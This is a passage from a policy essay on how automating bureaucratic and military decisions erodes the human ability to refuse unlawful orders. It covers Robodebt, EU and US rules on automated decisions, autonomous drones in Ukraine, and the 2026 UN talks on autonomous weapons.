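Both scandals began as attempts to save money or stop fraud, but the refusal argument also has a political version, in which a leader uses the same offices against his opponents. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 supporters of Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters took it to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in his safe and later handed it to a congressional committee.

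Walters could not have audited 490 people without revenue agents across the country, any of whom could have asked why every name belonged to a Democrat. If software selected people for audit, an official could target the same people just by changing its instructions, and could disguise the choice as a risk score. But human staff had not been a dependable safeguard either. From 1969 the tax service ran a special unit that kept files on thousands of activists and political organisations.

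Forethought argues that AI loyal to a head of state could greatly increase his power, even if no army used it, by making surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier. It might eventually let him stage what Forethought calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the limits on his own office. Officials can refuse, delay or report such work, which makes it slower and more likely to leak, but loyal software would do none of these things.

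A single senior official may be unable to delay access to a government system for long. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the US Treasury, resisted giving Elon Musk's associates access to the federal payment system, according to The Washington Post. He left within days, and the new Treasury secretary granted them access. Courts then restricted it for a time.

### The democratic objection

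Lebryk's case also shows why many people distrust bureaucratic refusal. He was an unelected official, and voters had just chosen a president who promised to cut spending. On this view, an official who obstructs a minister takes power from the voters, and software that does what the government asks is an improvement. In 2012, the year before his coalition won Australia's election, Tony Abbott said he wanted to tell the public service how to do things "on day one" rather than rely on its advice. Bovens and Zouridis describe an older form of the worry, that caseworkers become nameless policymakers whom nobody can hold to account.

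The usual reply distinguishes unlawful orders from unwelcome ones. An official who thinks a lawful benefit cut is cruel may argue against it in private, but she should then carry it out or resign. If the cut is unlawful, her refusal defends the decisions of an elected legislature against a minister who has no authority to ignore them. In Robodebt, the officials who said the law would have to change were not blocking the government, because ministers could have asked parliament to change it, although they would have met strong opposition. The officials who kept any mention of income averaging out of the cabinet submission did more to undermine elected government, because ministers were voting on a scheme they could not properly judge.

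Officials may disagree about what is lawful. A government lawyer advised in 2017 that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The advice cited no statute or court decision for this, but a junior clerk could not overrule it. Lebryk's opponents also believed they were entitled to the access they wanted.

A civil servant told to send a debt notice can usually wait for a legal ruling, an advantage that a soldier ordered to assault a parliament does not have. She can put her doubts in writing and send them to an ombudsman, an auditor or a court, which leaves the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Secret delay is harder to defend because, although it may protect people from an unlawful order, an official can also use it to block a lawful reform she dislikes without voters ever finding out. The democratic objection is therefore much stronger against officials who quietly substitute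 their own policy than against those who openly refuse to break the law.

### Rules on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a legislature can use it to permit automated decisions about taxes or benefits.

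Courts have made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's scoring is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning could cover a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk model. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in dismissing drivers. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

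Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority may therefore automate the calculation of a standard fee, but not the decision whether to waive it for hardship.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, which include many used for public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Agencies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028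 for AI in regulated products. Even if these duties had been in force, the act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software.

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets the rules for AI use at most federal agencies but does not cover national security systems. It uses the same definition of "high-impact" AI as the Homeland Security directive. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer may waive these requirements for a particular use with a written justification.

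These rules mainly protect people from machines' mistakes. Almost none protects an official who refuses an instruction, or sets how many officials must agree before an agency cuts off a thousand people. An agency could comply by having one trained reviewer hear appeals, and a leader would then need to win over only that reviewer.

### Software that tells officials what to decide

Recent cases offer clearer evidence of software directing civil servants than of software replacing them. In 2025 an engineer with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote an AI tool that marked Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. ProPublica reported that the tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. Officials still had to review its suggestions, but its output determined which contracts they had to defend, even though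 it had no information about the department's hospitals.

Australia went further in aged care. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter what they find about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets the level of support. The assessors cannot override it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. The department had received 834 requests for internal review when a Senate inquiry examined the tool. Assessors still visit people and gather the information, but they no longer interpret it or consent to the result. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but by July 2026 the lower house had not passed it.

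A 2026 bill on disability insurance would let computers make "evaluative determinations". Its explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. German law reserves such decisions for people. When Bovens and Zouridis wrote, software could handle only rules with a clear if-then structure, so vague standards gave officials some protection from automation. Language models can at least produce a plausible judgement on whether a person's needs are "reasonable", so the remaining protection is mostly legal. Ed Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, warned that the bill would also make automated decisions harder to review.

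The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies consult frontline staff when designing new programmes, tell the public when they automate decisions, and publish their algorithms for experts to examine. An October 2025 review of 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. In July 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to draw up a common framework. It had not yet decided which systems the rules would cover, how people could appeal or who would enforce them, according to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

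## What it costs to keep people in the chain

Critics of human-in-the-loop limits argue that people are too slow, that jamming can cut them off from their weapons, that they can be killed, and that a rival who does without them may win. Each objection is strong in some situations and very weak in others. Slowness, for example, is a serious problem for a warship under missile attack, but not for a caseworker who can leave a file until Monday.

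### A ship under attack

A warship's radar would first detect an anti-ship missile skimming the waves as it came over the horizon, about 27 km away. The missile would reach the ship in 90 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 30 seconds at 900 metres a second.

An officer can approve one shot. But if she needs 15 seconds to check each missile and approve an interceptor, and the enemy fires eight at once, she will need two minutes to handle them one at a time.

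| Missile speed | Time to impact | Shots she can approve | Missiles left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 90 seconds | 6 | 2 |
| 900 m/s | 30 seconds | 2 | 6 |

In practice, the position is worse, because interceptors take time to fly and some miss. Four officers working side by side could just about deal with eight fast missiles, but the enemy could then fire sixteen. If a person must approve each shot, the ship will probably be hit.

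The officer could instead approve the whole defence at once. If he takes 15 seconds to approve shooting at everything approaching low and fast from the north-east, the system has 75 seconds left against the slower missiles and 15 against the faster ones. Defense One (2025) reports that Dan Wald, director of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, proposed something similar for missile defence, moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

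Supervision is a weak check when the supervisor has 30 seconds, as the Patriot battery that fired by itself in 2003 showed. Most of the safety has to come from limits the captain sets beforehand, such as the hours when the system is on, the direction it covers, and the kinds and speeds of object it may attack. Airliners cruise at about 250 metres a second, so a system restricted to objects flying at 900 would not attack them. A missile flying at 300 is easier to confuse with an airliner, but the crew has three times as long to look at it as at one flying at 900.

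### The first 90 seconds of a missile's flight

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described a harder case to a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026. According to The Cipher Brief, he said that space-based interceptors for Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump wants to build, could "hopefully" hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, had gone further the year before, arguing that the shield's command and control must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

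Those 90 seconds have to cover every step. As a made-up example, suppose satellites took 30 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's path, and an interceptor took 45 seconds to reach it. That would leave 15 seconds, which is enough time for an officer to press a button but not for anyone to brief the President.

Porter may well be right about the moment of interception, but leaders can decide hours or days ahead whether to switch the system on. In a crisis they could order it to attack anything launched from certain missile fields during the next six hours, and otherwise keep it off. They would need to think carefully, since a rocket might be carrying a satellite, and shooting it down could start a war.

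The time pressure applies only to interception. A state that must shoot down a missile within 90 seconds can take longer to retaliate, as long as some of its own weapons would survive an attack. In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported missile launches from the United States to Stanislav Petrov. If an automated shield had responded, its interceptors would have found nothing to hit, but an automated arsenal that fired back at the United States could have killed millions of people.

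Most attacks on people leave even more time. A truck-mounted launcher may drive off in ten minutes, which gives an officer several minutes to decide, and buildings don't move. American staffs had prepared most of the strikes on Iran long before they were ordered. When reviewers are rushed, the reason is often that a commander wants more strikes, not that the enemy has left no time.

### Jamming in Ukraine

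Most small attack drones send video to an operator and receive commands back, and an enemy can jam both signals with radio noise. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, flew such drones for Ukraine in late 2024 and early 2025. He came away "a bit disillusioned" and wrote that they were highly susceptible to jamming (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*).

The usual remedy is a function called target lock. The operator flies the drone until he sees a target on his screen, then marks it. Software tracks the marked object through the camera and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says many Ukrainian drones have target lock, and that operators often lose the signal just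 before impact. According to Axe, Ukraine began using AI guidance on a large scale in short-range quadcopters in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since the spring, the fixed-wing drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys within about 150 miles of the front.

Target lock leaves the most important decision, what to attack, with a person. If a drone flying at 40 metres a second loses contact with its operator 400 metres from a truck, it flies the last ten seconds without him. The operator chose the truck and could have refused to, but he can no longer turn the drone away if a child walks up to the truck. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* that Ukrainian forces also steer some drones through fibre-optic cables to protect them from jamming. The cable lets the operator call off the attack until the end, but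 its length limits the drone's range.

Reports differ on how often drones go beyond this. Zhluktenko says people still play a significant part in every deployed system, especially in choosing the target. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (June 2026) reported that operators flew the drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy was perhaps possible but hardly desirable militarily. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognising targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukraine's drone forces publicise. The article also describes an arrangement between manual control and full autonomy, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and it then searches there by itself. An expert warns that a drone sent 200 km alone could make an error on the way and endanger civilians or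 its own side.

Russia appears to have gone further at least once. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the evidence that no one was steering it. The roughly six drones in the attack had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and none transmitted a signal. Investigators could read the images and code on the one that struck the station because the Russians had not encrypted them. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it picked its own aiming point, probably the propane tanks. It hit a wall instead, according to Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International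 Studies in Washington, told the New York Times that this might be the first documented case of such Russian drones killing civilians.

The account depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising it, although reporters saw the computers in two similar drones. It is also unclear how common the weapon is. Ukraine says Russia has been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May. But according to the news site DSnews, a Ukrainian radio expert known as Flash claimed three days before the strike that Russia was already using it in large numbers.

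Ukraine may have tried something more extreme two years earlier. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) reports a claim by a drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. According to the Ukrainian outlet TSN, a military unit launched ten quadcopters that flew 3 to 5 km to the front and then attacked whatever they found in a set area, with no link to an operator. A piloted drone sent in afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck. Kokhanovskyi was not present, no video exists, and he says Ukraine never adopted the method.

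Industry representatives at the same press conference said that the Ukrainian government forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. They presumably meant AI choosing the target, since target lock is so widespread. But Meduza reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently, so any ban must have exceptions or have been relaxed.

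Jamming is therefore a good argument against requiring that a person be able to stop an attack at every moment, but a much weaker one against requiring that a person choose the target, because an operator can usually do that before the signal fails. The exception is an area so heavily jammed that no operator can see into it. There, an army must either send a drone that searches for targets by itself or leave the targets alone.

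### Soldiers' lives

The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that it is wrong to order someone to take a lethal risk that does not help achieve a worthwhile goal. On his view, other things being equal, a commander in a just war has a duty to send a remotely piloted aircraft if it can do the job as well as a crewed one. A bomb-disposal officer who walked up to a bomb when she could have sent her robot would be risking her life needlessly.

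The argument is especially strong in Ukraine, where drones cause 75% to 85% of the casualties in the front-line zone, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Crews who launch short-range drones near the front are in danger because the enemy hunts them, contrary to the Australian Army Research Centre's claim that drones deliver lethal effects "at no risk to the operator". If jamming lets only 30% of a unit's drones succeed, the unit needs 100 flights to destroy 30 trucks. If target lock doubles the success rate to 60%, it needs 50, and its crews are exposed half as often.

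That gain comes from software that finishes an attack, and the unit gets it even when a person chooses each truck. Letting the drone choose as well would protect the crew further only if choosing kept them in danger for longer, or if the army could then use a smaller crew. Strawser argued for remotely piloted aircraft and treated weapons that act independently as a separate matter.

His principle also concerns needless risk. If an operator's presence allows him to spare a family or refuse to shell a city, the risk he runs does some good. This answer is uncomfortable because the soldier bears the risk while strangers receive most of the benefit. A conscript defending his country against an invasion could fairly complain that his government was keeping him in range of enemy drones so that he could refuse an order it never intended to give. He would have less reason to complain about guarding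 a ministry in peacetime, when the risk is small and his fellow citizens benefit from his ability to refuse.

### A rival without limits

Amy McAuliffe worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that battlefield incentives will remove people from targeting completely. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* considers the same pressure on a country under attack, and asks how it should balance survival against ethics. An army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to a faster one that doesn't. Its scruples would then protect nobody, because the winner would not share them.

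Two rivals can both end up worse off by removing people from their chains of command. Each gains an advantage if it removes them while the other keeps them, and each fears that the other will do so first. Once both have done it, neither has an advantage, and both governments command forces that cannot refuse orders. Fujimoto and Benz draw on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that war is not a zero-sum game, so enemies can sometimes both benefit from limiting their weapons. They also explain that limits on AI are harder to agree on than limits on nuclear weapons because private companies lead the development, small laboratories can make advances without large, visible factories, and the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating. A state therefore cannot count on a treaty to solve the problem.

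How much a state loses by keeping people in the chain depends on which decisions it reserves for them. Horowitz and colleagues credit mass-produced drones with much of Ukraine's recent success, including retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026. Ukraine built about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and was on course for five to six million in 2026. At 5.5 million a year, that is roughly 15,000 a day. If each needed a two-person crew for an hour, they would take 30,000 working hours a day, or 3,750 people on eight-hour shifts. Even if the true number were several times higher, a country at war could find them, so the shortage of people does not yet force Ukraine to let drones choose their own targets.

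Ukraine has also had every reason to use whatever works, yet according to most reports, its operators still choose the targets. This suggests that removing them would not yet bring much advantage, though that may be because the software is not good enough. If it improves, the rivalry objection will quickly become stronger.

Keeping a country's police human gives foreign armies no advantage, so the objection has little to do with a government's power over its own people. The danger is that a leader can buy machines for a foreign war and then use them against his own people, as in Forethought's scenario of a rushed robot army.

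### Which limits survive

These objections are decisive against a rule that a person must approve every shot. More workable limits would depend on what the machine attacks, where and for how long, whose population is at risk, and whether the machine makes decisions or only carries them out.

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from the Stop Killer Robots campaign coalition, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would not cover interceptors aimed at missiles. But attacks on objects can kill people too. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for propane tanks, and a truck or a warship has people inside. To meet the speed objection, the exemption only needs to cover incoming missiles, shells and drones, which have nobody aboard and will do damage within seconds.

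Limits on area and time help if everything likely to enter the area is a legitimate target. A ship's captain can choose a stretch of open sea and switch the system off when the attack is over. Kokhanovskyi's ten quadcopters also had a set area and could not fly for long, but they would have killed a surrendering soldier or a villager who had stayed behind. An open-ended search is worse, because conditions can change after anyone last looked.

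Whether force is used against an enemy army or the government's own population matters more than whether it is used abroad or at home. Ukraine, for example, is fighting an enemy army on its own soil. A city may need automatic defences against missiles, but that is no reason for its police to use armed robots against a crowd.

A machine can also be allowed to carry out orders but not to give them. An interceptor that destroys a missile is carrying out a captain's standing order. A system that went on to bomb the airfield the missile came from would be starting a new attack, possibly in a country that was not yet at war, and a person usually has time to make that decision.

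| Situation | Can a person approve each attack? | Limit that remains practical |
|---|---|---|
| Salvo against a ship | No | A captain switches the defence on and sets its area, duration and targets |
| Interception just after launch | Probably not | Leaders choose in advance when it may fire and at which launch sites |
| Drone under jamming | Usually, before the signal fails | A person chooses the target |
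| Planned strike on a building | Yes | A person approves the strike after a proper review |
| Force against a crowd at home | Yes | An officer decides on each use of force |

### Lines that would preserve refusal

One well-trained reviewer may be enough to catch a machine's mistakes, but preserving the ability to refuse orders takes more people. Four ways of limiting AI's role would keep those people in a position to refuse.

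The simplest measure is to require human commanders at set levels, such as at the head of every company, battalion and brigade. The refusal argument implies this requirement, and American law meets only a small part of it by reserving combatant commands for officers. Each commander would have to know what the operation was for and be able to stop it, or the rank would be ceremonial. As with the five officers in the earlier example, every extra commander who can refuse makes an unlawful order more likely to fail. These commanders would add minutes to an operation but need not slow down a ship's defences, because they could approve those in advance.

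Two-person authorisation comes from Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, who described it as a way to override a robot's refusal to fire. Extending it to every deployment of armed machines at home is an inference from the refusal argument, not their proposal. For overriding a refusal, they suggested that the second person be the operator's superior. It should instead be someone from another institution, such as a court, whom the ruler could not dismiss.

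A third possibility, also only implied by the argument, is to require a minimum share of humans in the forces a government can use at home. In the earlier example, a ruler needed 700 of his 1,000 soldiers, so more than 300 people had to refuse to stop him. If M of the 1,000 are machines, the share of the remaining people who must refuse is 300 ÷ (1,000 − M). To keep this share at 40% or less, the ruler can have no more than 250 machines, so at least 75% of the force must be human.

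Counting each robot as one soldier would be misleading if a robot could do the work of five, because 50 robots would then do the work of 250 soldiers and use up the whole allowance. The minimum for humans would also have to apply to each unit, since a coup may need only a few units. The minimum would achieve little if the ruler filled the human posts with loyalists.

Forethought proposed the fourth option, split control, under which no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup. How well this works depends heavily on how control is split. Suppose four commanders each control 250 of 1,000 machines, and a plotter needs 700. He needs three commanders to cooperate, so he fails only if at least two refuse. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that he fails is only about 5%. If the machines instead can't operate at home without codes from all four commanders,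 a single refusal stops him, and the chance rises to 34%.

If an order needs all four codes and each commander wrongly refuses one lawful order in a hundred, the group will block about 4% of lawful orders. An enemy could also paralyse the force by killing or bribing one commander. A state facing invasion could not accept these risks for its air defences or front-line drones. It could accept them more easily for armed machines used against its own citizens, because it could still send human police while the commanders argued.

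## Human control in the international talks on autonomous weapons

Many states want common rules on autonomous weapons, because a government that keeps people in charge of its weapons may worry about rivals that do not. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty itself contains mostly general provisions. The bans and limits are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join.

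The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A single country can therefore block a new protocol, even one it would never have joined. The parties did agree in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before such weapons had spread. But they could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines, so supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty, which 122 states signed in Ottawa in 1997.

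In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as states objected. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the account he gave of this work to a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

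### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

The British campaign group Article 36 put forward the idea of meaningful human control in 2013. The group wanted a person to control each attack, and it set three requirements. The people responsible had to have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, one of them had to take a positive step to start the attack, and they had to answer for the result. If an army followed this standard, somebody would have a chance to refuse each attack.

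Many governments took up the phrase, but the United States preferred its own standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, which does not require a person to approve each attack. The experts' drafts used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which would let the amount of control vary. A commander might approve an airstrike individually but switch on a ship's missile defences for an hour. This flexibility answers the objection that people are too slow to approve every shot, but it also lets a state argue that its circumstances call for hardly any control. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that in March 2026 several states wanted binding language requiring such judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, while others sharply disagreed.

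According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, In den Bosch moved the phrase from a section of the draft on existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made it look more like a new duty.

By the last day of the talks the wording had become "control and human judgment". Earlier that week, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns. In the later wording "human" clearly applies only to "judgment", so a state could argue that software can supply the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye spoke only for itself, but the wording allows its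 reading. Some critics had expected the wording to weaken. A side event that week, listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

### What the experts agreed

The experts adopted their text by consensus. The official date is 4 September 2026, but In den Bosch had suggested stopping the clock, and the talks ended early the next day. The text is not binding. It takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, which means prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest.

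The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention in those tasks. In den Bosch told delegates that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A Phalanx gun on a warship would therefore seem to count even if its crew never switched on the automatic mode.

Whether a system meets the definition also depends on who narrows down the targets. In den Bosch explained that a system counts if its operators give it a category, such as tanks, and it determines which tanks to attack. It apparently does not count if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group, such as one armoured formation. A Ukrainian drone that pursues a truck its operator has marked would presumably also fall outside the definition, as would Gospel, which only recommends targets.

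States also argued for years about whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, most wanted to delete it, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it. The word could matter if anyone tried to apply the definition to a machine that fires tear gas or rubber bullets.

The prohibitions mostly restate the law of war. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), barred states from directing autonomous weapons at civilians and required any use to follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It also barred states from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures.

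On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed a paragraph covering manufacturing. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he thought "should" might weaken duties they already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The adopted text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, but it does not specify which systems those are, so a state that believes its drones can tell soldiers from civilians can accept the rule and keep the drones.

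The most practical part of the text covers the limits people set on a weapon before using it. In 2023 the experts had already agreed that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The draft under discussion at the start of September 2026 added limits on the number of attacks. It also required that only people could change the weapon's targets and mission, and that they could deactivate it. Türkiye's statement on the last day shows that the rule on changing the mission was still in the text, and In den Bosch later said that the agreed version specified how people exercise control. But the campaigner Nicole van Rooijen told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" the text in the final hours, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement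 at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The March draft recognised that states cannot transfer accountability to machines and referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the point about accountability and insisted that such chains "will and must always be human". The adopted text keeps measures on responsibility and accountability.

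Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was cut from the draft at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of war), whereas the draft covered all applicable international law. Of the provisions on predictability, only one requirement remains, which In den Bosch described as requiring that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

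### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

A tank is a military objective by nature, but a school is one only while an army is using it, for example as a headquarters. Software may recognise the building without detecting who is inside. Under the ICRC's rule, an autonomous weapon could not attack the school even while an army was using it, though a person could still order an attack. The rule would also have forbidden the use of the drone that apparently searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, even if Russian commanders had believed that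 soldiers were refuelling there.

The case for banning weapons that target people rests on a similar problem. A machine would have to recognise surrenders and determine whether a civilian was taking a direct part in the fighting, because civilians are lawful targets only while they do. Better software might reduce mistakes, but the ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines choosing who dies.

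The ban would limit how a country under attack could defend itself. Ukraine might want drones that find advancing infantry where jamming has cut off every operator, and the ICRC's proposal would forbid them. Still, these bans are easier to check than a general duty to obey the law, since an inspector could at least ask whether a weapon has been programmed to recognise people.

The experts adopted neither ban. The ICRC nevertheless considered the draft strong enough for negotiations to start in 2027. Stop Killer Robots agreed that negotiations should begin but said that states had yet to deal with weapons that target people.

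### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, Reuters reported. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

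Diplomats said that some official sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure, according to the Greek site Infocom. Delegates spent hours arguing over a few words, and the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as the Swiss broadcaster RTS reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

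The experts have a mandate for 2027 and 2028. They will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and, in 2028, recommend its legal form, Anews reports. The mandate creates no new restrictions in the meantime, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Every party would have to consent to a binding protocol, and governments would then have to ratify it.

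Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports the ICRC's view that states missed an opportunity. The ICRC urges them to act on a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

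The experts now have to develop an instrument, which is slightly more than an agreement to keep talking. But the opponents kept what they most wanted, the ability to prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia mainly argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing reason for preventive bans and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. He accepted that people must control them but said each state should choose how, which would let Russia judge whether its own drones are under human control.

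The United States also prefers national guidelines. In September it asked for flexibility in the passages on human judgment. Its delegate said his main concern was that the text state legal principles accurately, given that states belong to different treaties. That is a fair concern about any document that mixes existing law with new proposals. Türkiye, which is outside one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, raised the same issue about its own treaty commitments, and added that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data.

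Supporters of binding rules answer that existing law leaves too much unsettled. A commander must take precautions to spare civilians, but no treaty specifies how long an autonomous weapon may search or how large an area it may cover. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and said another round of discussion would not settle the disputes left over from September. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), because armies will find it harder to give up weapons they already rely on.

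The ban on blinding lasers suggests that states can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. But those lasers were easy to describe and few generals thought they needed them, whereas autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon and is often just software. A general ban on autonomous weapons is therefore much less likely to succeed than a ban on particular uses.

Polls suggest that most people share the campaigners' unease. In a December 2020 Ipsos survey of 28 countries, about three in five adults opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. That opposition may not be very firm. In experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to use such weapons if this would protect American troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries were doing so.

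### Negotiating somewhere else

Any party to the convention can propose a new protocol under Article 8. If a majority of the parties agree, currently at least 65, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. By September, 70 parties had said they wanted to move to negotiations, which would be enough if all of them also supported this procedure. States could also turn to the General Assembly, where they vote and no single country can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots argues that those who still value international law should go ahead even if others refuse.

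Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing the issue elsewhere would be counterproductive, and Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the work. The best argument for their position is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would not join a treaty they had opposed. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign even a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites Horowitz's warning after the summit that international talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

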